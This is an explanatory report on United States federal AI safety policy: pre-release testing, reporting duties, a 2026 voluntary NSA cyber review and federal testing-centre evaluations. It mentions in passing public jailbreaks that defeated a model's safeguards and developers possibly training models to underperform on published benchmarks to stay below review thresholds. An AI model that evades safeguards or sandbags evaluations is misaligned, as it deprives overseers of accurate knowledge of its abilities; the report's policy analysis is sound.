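# United States federal policy on AI safety and what developers must do before releasing a model

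## Pre-release duties and the federal record to 2025

As of December 2026, United States federal policy on the safety of advanced AI consists largely of voluntary arrangements. No federal statute requires developers to test a powerful model or show it to the government before releasing it. Jonathan Tam writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the administration has mostly preferred to let industry lead on safeguards. His examples are the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a framework under which the government evaluates models for cybersecurity. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make audits or evaluations mandatory, but none has become law. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore state in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that no single, comprehensive federal law governs AI development or use.

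Federal law imposes no pre-release duty, meaning something a developer must do before it makes a model available outside the company. Developers are still subject to other laws. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted frontier AI statutes, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ordinary federal law also applies to what people do with AI, and the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *America's AI Action Plan* that neither the Trump administration nor congressional Republicans had proposed to make "the AI did it" a defence. But ordinary law mostly acts after someone has suffered harm.

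### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Because that level rises as the technology advances, lawmakers usually specify which models they mean by setting a threshold above which a duty applies. They can base the threshold on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model), the developer's revenue, or the model's measured capability.

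Building such a model takes months. In pre-training, the developer runs a vast amount of text, code and images through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the network predicts that material well. Further training, with human feedback and tasks that a computer can grade, turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that carries out work with software tools. Along the way, the developer's staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals, filters and limits on access, that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. In red-teaming, a common kind of evaluation, testers attack the model to find its flaws.

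Next, the company often starts using the model itself. Engineers and researchers use it to write code and run experiments. This use, called internal deployment, can begin well before the public hears of the model and continues after release.

Release comes last and takes several forms. A company can offer the model through an app or a programming interface, which keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets it add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights ("open weights") for anyone to download, but no one can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

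The period before release matters because, barring theft, the developer still controls every copy of the model. If a test result is worrying, the developer can delay release, strengthen safeguards or limit access to fewer users, all of which are small burdens compared with releasing the model unchanged. The same result is less useful after release, because customers have built products on the model, some misuse may already have happened, and open weights cannot be recalled.

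This is a good argument for placing some duties at release, but not all of them. A model can do damage inside the company that built it, a thief can copy the weights before launch, and users regularly find abilities that the developer's testers missed. The only federal duty that existed, from early 2024 to January 2025, started at training and was not specifically tied to release.

### What each legal instrument can compel

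Four instruments come up repeatedly in American AI policy, and they differ greatly in what they can make a private company do. Much of the confusion about this policy comes from treating anything signed by a president or a company as "regulation".

Only a statute, a law enacted by Congress, can put a wholly new federal duty on private companies. Congress could require certain tests, create a licence, set fines, or give an agency hold power, the legal authority to delay, restrict or block a model's release. It did something similar for medicines by barring companies from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

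An agency rule fills in the detail of a statute. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule. Only the final rule is binding, and it binds companies much as a statute does. The agency has only the power that Congress gave it, and courts strike down rules that exceed that power.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds companies only when the president is using a power that Congress has granted. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills by executive order because no statute had given him that power. A president can also influence companies through federal purchasing, as President Trump did in July 2025 with an order on "woke AI". Arnold & Porter explain that under this order agencies may buy only language models that meet the administration's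 standards of truth-seeking and neutrality. A vendor whose product fails must pay to decommission it. The order does not bind developers with no federal customers, and a later president can revoke it without Congress.

The government can publicise a company's voluntary commitment and complain when the company breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceiving consumers, and a false public commitment might qualify, but the agency would have to show that the company misled people, which is different from showing that it released a dangerous model.

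### The promises of July 2023

The federal record on pre-release testing starts with voluntary commitments, the weakest of these instruments. On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September.

In the first of eight commitments, the companies promised to red-team their models internally and externally before release. The testing would cover risks including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber capabilities, the effects of connecting a model to tools, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. The remaining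 commitments included watermarks for AI-generated content and research on social harms.

Most of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market. They didn't require a model to meet any standard before release, so a company could test its model, find something alarming and release it anyway without violating them. Companies could also choose their own outside testers. The signatories said they meant to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, which has not happened at the federal level.

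### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order instructed agencies, but Section 4.2 applied to private companies, so it needed a basis in statute.

Biden's lawyers chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep American industry able to supply the military. One section of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of whether the industrial base can support the national defence, and wilful refusal to comply is a crime. Presidents had long since delegated the power to the Commerce Department,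 which used it for industry surveys. The section therefore gave the government a solid enough legal basis for asking questions, but it is much harder to find anything in it that would let an official forbid the release of a product.

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what Biden's lawyers called potential dual-use foundation models. The definition of that term has several parts. The model trains on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

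- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so a company could not avoid the duty by citing its filters. This was a sensible choice because safeguards can fail.

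However, a definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply at the planning stage, when the duty was meant to begin, because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Section 4.2(b) therefore required Commerce to set technical conditions. Until it did, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences such as DNA.

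Companies above the threshold had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis". They had to describe their current and planned training activities, including the physical and digital security around the training process. They had to say who owned and possessed the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the model's results in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies were to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list closely follows the testing promises of July 2023, to which Biden added a legal duty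 to tell the government the results.

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, with links between the machines faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at this threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the other threshold of 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of that maximum.

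Section 4.2 also covered foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. He relied on a different statute for this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The rule that stayed a proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, first sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, so the duty was applied at least once. On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the survey recurring.

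A company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting, or planned within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it had or planned to acquire a large cluster. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop emailing BIS.

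The questions would have covered the three subjects in Biden's order and a fourth, "other information" bearing on safety, reliability or national security. BIS listed the fourth as if the order had required it, but the order's text has only three, so the bureau seems to have added it. The addition was potentially a large one, because it would have let officials ask about nearly anything to do with a model's safety.

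BIS also raised the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey, and it defined training to include fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States, but not to foreign developers with no such tie.

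The burden looks light. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the new survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau also noted that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The design still drew objections. For example, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the use of computing thresholds.

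BIS spent much of the notice explaining what a law about military supply had to do with AI safety tests. It argued that defence manufacturers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies were making them and whether to encourage more. The government also needed test results and security details, because an unreliable model could cause accidents and a hacked one could fail when the military needed it. Finally, it needed to know about dangerous capabilities because adversaries might use the models too. This last argument is the closest to what people usually mean by AI safety, but it has the weakest link to industrial supply, and a company challenging the rule in court would probably have started there.

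The reports would have informed officials, but the public would have learned little from them. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence, so outside researchers would have had no way to check the reports.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still an unfinished rule in mid-November 2024, according to the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents. Commerce did not complete it before the change of administration.

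### The revocation of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation appears in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), as item (ggg) in a list of 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from climate policy to the Census. The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, border policy and inflation, and do not mention AI.

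Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but many accounts credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Trump did so himself in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), where he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Order 14179. But Order 14179 itself refers to Biden's order as already revoked. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, sent under the same title as the January 20 order, Trump also reported that Order 14148 had revoked it (White House, 2025).

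Order 14179, published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2025), dealt with what agencies had already done under Biden's order. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told three of his advisers to review the agencies' actions and identify any that stood in the way of that policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant every available exemption until they could finish. Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days, but the order placed no duties on developers.

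The loss is easy to overstate, because Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to submit reports but did not expressly require them to run tests. The order did declare it policy to test for risks from AI systems "before they are put to use". But until NIST developed its testing guidance, a company that had run no red-team tests on biological weapons could lawfully have reported that it had no results. The clause about tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" seems to assume that tests would take place, but a duty to run them would have had to be inferred from that clause alone. NIST's task under the order was to write guidelines to help developers run tests, and the Defense Production Act provision behind the reporting duty concerns information.

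The order also gave no one the power to hold back a release. A developer could have reported alarming test results and released the model the next day. Under the quarterly schedule BIS proposed, it could even have released the model before reporting the results, because no deadline depended on the release date.

The federal government therefore lost a compulsory source of information. While the requirement was in force, officials could make a company report a very large training run before it began, the security around the model's weights, and whatever its testers had found. The company could not report only the favorable parts. After January 2025, developers could still share all of this with the government, but they decided what to share and when. How much that matters depends on how much one trusts companies to volunteer bad news, and the requirement did not last long enough to show what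 officials would have done with the information.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a similar survey if Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering power in force. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods.

### Evaluation in the AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had asked for came out on July 23, 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the most powerful frontier models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also argues that because the United States is ahead, the dangers in its models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

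They recommend that the government evaluate frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leading the work. The Biden administration set up this Commerce Department unit as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Commerce renamed it in June 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). They also recommend that CAISI examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers and keep their evaluations up to date.

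"In partnership" means that a developer can decline. America's AI Action Plan uses stronger language on its next topic, biosecurity. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The government can impose that condition because it pays for the research. Frontier developers do not depend on federal grants in the same way, so a comparable requirement for them would probably have needed a statute or another attempt to use the Defense Production Act.

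Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the passage on evaluations and put it first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency actions that followed. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe thought new regulatory requirements unlikely at first, since CAISI has no power to issue regulations. It thought binding rules could still follow later if CAISI's evaluations found risks that another agency already had the power to address.

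## The June 2026 executive order and its voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, a little over ten months after the AI Action Plan. Most of the order is about defending government and private computer systems against hackers. Section 3 sets up a voluntary process through which developers can show the government their most capable AI models before release.

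### How the order came about

In April 2026 a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. Defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws in their own software, but attackers can use it to break in before those flaws are fixed. Whoever gets the model first has an advantage, and much of the order is about giving that advantage to defenders.

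White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans around the end of April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without any power to block them, but others seem to have wanted more. Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the vetting mandatory, and Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) recounts that some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". The comparison implied that officials could keep a model off the market, as the Food and Drug Administration can with a new medicine. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that any such power to block models would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. It wanted developers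 to keep sharing models voluntarily with the Commerce Department's testing centre instead.

By late May the White House had a draft ready to sign that already ruled out mandatory licensing and offered developers a way to give the government access for up to 90 days. Technology executives had assembled at the White House for the ceremony when Trump withdrew the order, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Lennett attributes the withdrawal to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

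The order he signed on June 2 was nearly identical to the earlier version, but it shortened the review from 90 days to 30. On paper the companies gained little, since both versions let a developer offer fewer days or none. They may have objected less to the length of the review than to the government having one at all.

### Section 3, step by step

Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a test and design a framework around it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, while CISA defends civilian ones. These three agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre.

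The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The tasks here presumably include finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, but the order doesn't list them. The agencies must also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is above the threshold without being told what the threshold is.

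The secret measure of capability differs from Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, which any developer could check with arithmetic. Capability is closer to what officials worry about, but companies cannot apply a secret measure themselves. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public will not get the chance to comment on the criteria that it normally gets with a federal standard.

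The NSA Director makes the decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order is unclear about what that decision covers, because the words "such a determination" follow a sentence about setting the threshold and could refer to the threshold, the designation of particular models, or both. Ropes & Gray treat the Director as the gatekeeper for models and call it notable that Trump chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, but a foreign developer may hesitate to give its best model to a US intelligence agency, and its own government may object.

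The process begins when a developer asks the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. The Director cannot require a developer to submit a model. If the model meets the designation, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners".

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to a limited group of trusted partners, which comes before public release. Many journalists, including Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, count them back from public release instead. (The phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government is a trusted partner too.) Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 15. Under the order, the government's access could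 begin on September 1. If the 30 days were counted from public release, it would begin on October 16, two weeks after the banks and power companies got the model. The order sets no minimum length for the partner stage and has no provision for a developer that skips it.

Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order adds some detail. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If the arrangement works, the partners will find and fix their weaknesses before attackers can use the same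 model.

The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, and early access to the best model is valuable for reasons unrelated to security. Ropes & Gray warns that this may create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors do.

### What the order leaves out

A developer that never contacts the NSA breaks no rule. A developer that does share a covered model can release it the next day, because the order gives officials no power to delay a release. If reviewers found that a model could take over the control software of a power grid, the order would not require the developer to fix the problem, strengthen its safeguards or even reply. The order also sets no standard for a model to pass or fail.

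The benchmark covers only cyber risk, while Biden's order and the Action Plan both covered other risks too, such as biological weapons. The June order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone build a biological weapon.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This conceded less than it might seem, because Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, as Just Security points out, and the order invokes none. The clause also applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law. An agency can therefore still restrict a model under another statute, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

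Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Section 3 calls for protecting a developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but a participating developer whose model leaked from a government computer would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the agencies had met their deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meetings. The administration told attendees that it did not plan to publish the document.

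Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which defines a covered model as one that exceeds a cyber threshold. The classified benchmark may supply the missing definitions, or the agencies may have widened the review beyond hacking.

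The framework leaves out open models, and Axios' sources say that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Officials told companies they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, because a check before release matters most for open weights, which nobody can recall. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the framework also leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. That objection is weaker, because a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA anyway.

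Several officials from across the administration carry out the review. They asked for models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to the version customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems. It is unclear whether 30 days is enough for serious testing.

During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment, which many governance proposals neglect. But the limit could also apply to federal employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk while the government has access.

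The framework has apparently been in use since the summer, though public evidence is limited. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted Astra, its new flagship model, for review, and called the process "productive". He also spoke of working with "the safety institutes", so the testing centre may have been involved alongside or instead of the NSA. Officials had looked at some models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's debut on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Other models may have been reviewed since without the public knowing, because neither the companies nor the administration have to publish results or say who took part.

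Attempts to obtain the framework's text have failed so far. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, seeking the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the review (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

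For the framework itself, the government relied on exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Act, which respectively protect classified national security information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal communications such as drafts and legal advice. The use of exemption 1 seems to conflict with a White House official's defense of the secrecy in August, when the official told Axios that officials need not "broadcast" things just because they are unclassified. Exemption 5 may not fit either, since it does not usually protect a policy that an agency has finished and adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had also filed a request, and he told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

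### The dispute over secrecy

More than two dozen organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, invites regulatory capture and entrenches the biggest labs' models. They also want Congress to see it while members write their own bills, some of which would make a review mandatory.

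The disadvantage could take several forms. A company that knows the terms can plan its release dates around them and prepare its staff. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to consider getting security clearances for staff who will handle classified evaluations. This is much easier for a company with thousands of employees. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that customers may come to prefer models the government has reviewed. According to Semafor, firms that officials did not brief may also stay out of the review because they know so little about it.

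However, a small developer outside the framework also avoids the wait and the access restrictions, so exclusion could help it catch up. The complaint is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a company lost business because it had not read the seven pages.

According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still evolving. The security argument is sound for the benchmark, because publishing its hacking tasks would show adversaries what the NSA can test for and perhaps which weaknesses it knows about. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the published tasks so that it stays below the threshold.

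The argument is much harder to apply to the rest. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The order likewise classifies the benchmarking process but contains no such instruction for the framework. A hacker would gain little from knowing who conducts the review, how long it lasts, how officials choose trusted partners and what happens to a developer's data. The coalition concedes that some portions may have to stay secret, so a redacted version would meet most of its demands. Officials also have little reason to withhold the document because it may change, since agencies often revise public guidance.

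### Too weak or too coercive

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", as Lennett reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in the same week about "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". In August he told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he called more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from Biden.

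The order's text supports Sanders, while Thierer's argument depends on the government's actions around it. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the controls, rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Commerce did not need the June order because it acted under export-control law, though that law is a strained fit according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

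Two weeks later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called it "bad news". The sequence closely resembles the one in Section 3, and it took place more than a month before the agencies finished the framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day as the announcement, treated the two episodes as proof that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval system.

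"Proof" is too strong a word for the GPT-5.6 case. OpenAI may have agreed because it feared being treated as Anthropic was, because it wanted good relations with a large customer, or because it thought a staged release was sensible for a model that can find software flaws. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but a company that does may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being picked as a trusted partner. Companies therefore have reasons to agree even if no official threatens them.

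The government could still abuse its role. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that letting the government help choose partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was already in such a conflict and had sued over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. Because the criteria are secret and the partners unnamed, the public would have no way of finding out if this happened.

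Sanders and Thierer can both be right because they are describing different things. The order does not compel anyone, but the government can still pressure companies through export controls, contracts and access. This combination is poor for safety. A developer that fears the Commerce Department has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, but it still does not know what its model must be able to withstand before release.

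## The federal testing centre

The government had been testing frontier models for almost two years before the June order set up its review. A small unit of NIST does the testing, with developers' consent. It cannot write rules, require developers to submit a model, or delay a release.

### Three names

The Biden administration announced the unit in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to advance the science and practice of AI safety across a range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. NIST was a suitable agency to house the institute because it specialises in measurement and writes standards that companies mostly adopt by choice.

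Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the announcement, in which the department criticized censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". However, the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

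The change of mission was more important than the change of name. The centre kept its testing work but was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained several jobs that have more to do with competition than safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them: assessing foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, tracking how the United States compares with its rivals, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas, the first of which was spreading AI through the American economy. The one closest to testing models before release was "the secure deployment of U.S. AI".

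The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from autumn 2026. It followed an executive order that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This time the change seems to have been mostly in wording. Under its mission, the centre still leads only unclassified evaluations, so it does not lead the classified cyber benchmark central to the June order.

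### How a voluntary agreement works

In August 2024 the institute announced its first two agreements with developers, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

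On May 5, 2026, the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI. The five developers with agreements do not include Meta or Amazon, which both signed the White House promises of July 2023.

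The centre has two other agreements, neither of which gives it access to unreleased models. One, with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, supports evaluations when agencies buy AI through a federal platform called USAi. The other is a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. NIST lists both in its news, and they appear to date from early 2026.

Testing under the developer agreements starts when a company gives the centre a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it, and a user who bypasses the refusal will get the answer. To measure the underlying ability, testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse. They can test the safeguards separately by attacking the version customers will use.

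The centre's staff run the tests, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. The developer gets the results and decides what to do with them. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". The centre does not pass or fail models, and a company can release its model whatever the testers find.

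*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the terms of the 2026 agreements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many days before release a company must provide its model, whether it can hold back a particular model, or whether the centre needs the company's permission to publish. Permission to publish matters most to anyone who wants to use the results. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it had published reports on only a few.

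Developers can publish findings themselves in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits. But they choose what goes into it, so it is a poor substitute for a report by the testers.

### What the published tests found

The institute published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart in November 2024. It covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the two institutes had tested before its release that October. They looked at biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American testers tried public jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. They noted that other researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

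Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before the report came out, and the report does not appear to attribute any change in the model to the tests. The case illustrates how the agreements leave the release decision to the developer. A finding that most public jailbreaks work would be a reason for delay under almost any mandatory safeguard standard, but there was none. Rival models had the same weakness, so Anthropic would have gained little from waiting alone.

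According to UK AISI, the second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, came out on December 18, 2024, 13 days after the model's release. One part of the American testing used 40 public hacking challenges. In each, the model works as an agent and succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated system or cracking a code. o1 solved 18 of the challenges (45%), and the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved.

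The result shows progress, but a difference of four challenges is small, and these exercises are easier than attacking a defended network. Testers also had limited time, and different tools or more attempts might have raised the score. As with Claude, there is no public evidence that the tests led OpenAI to change the model before release.

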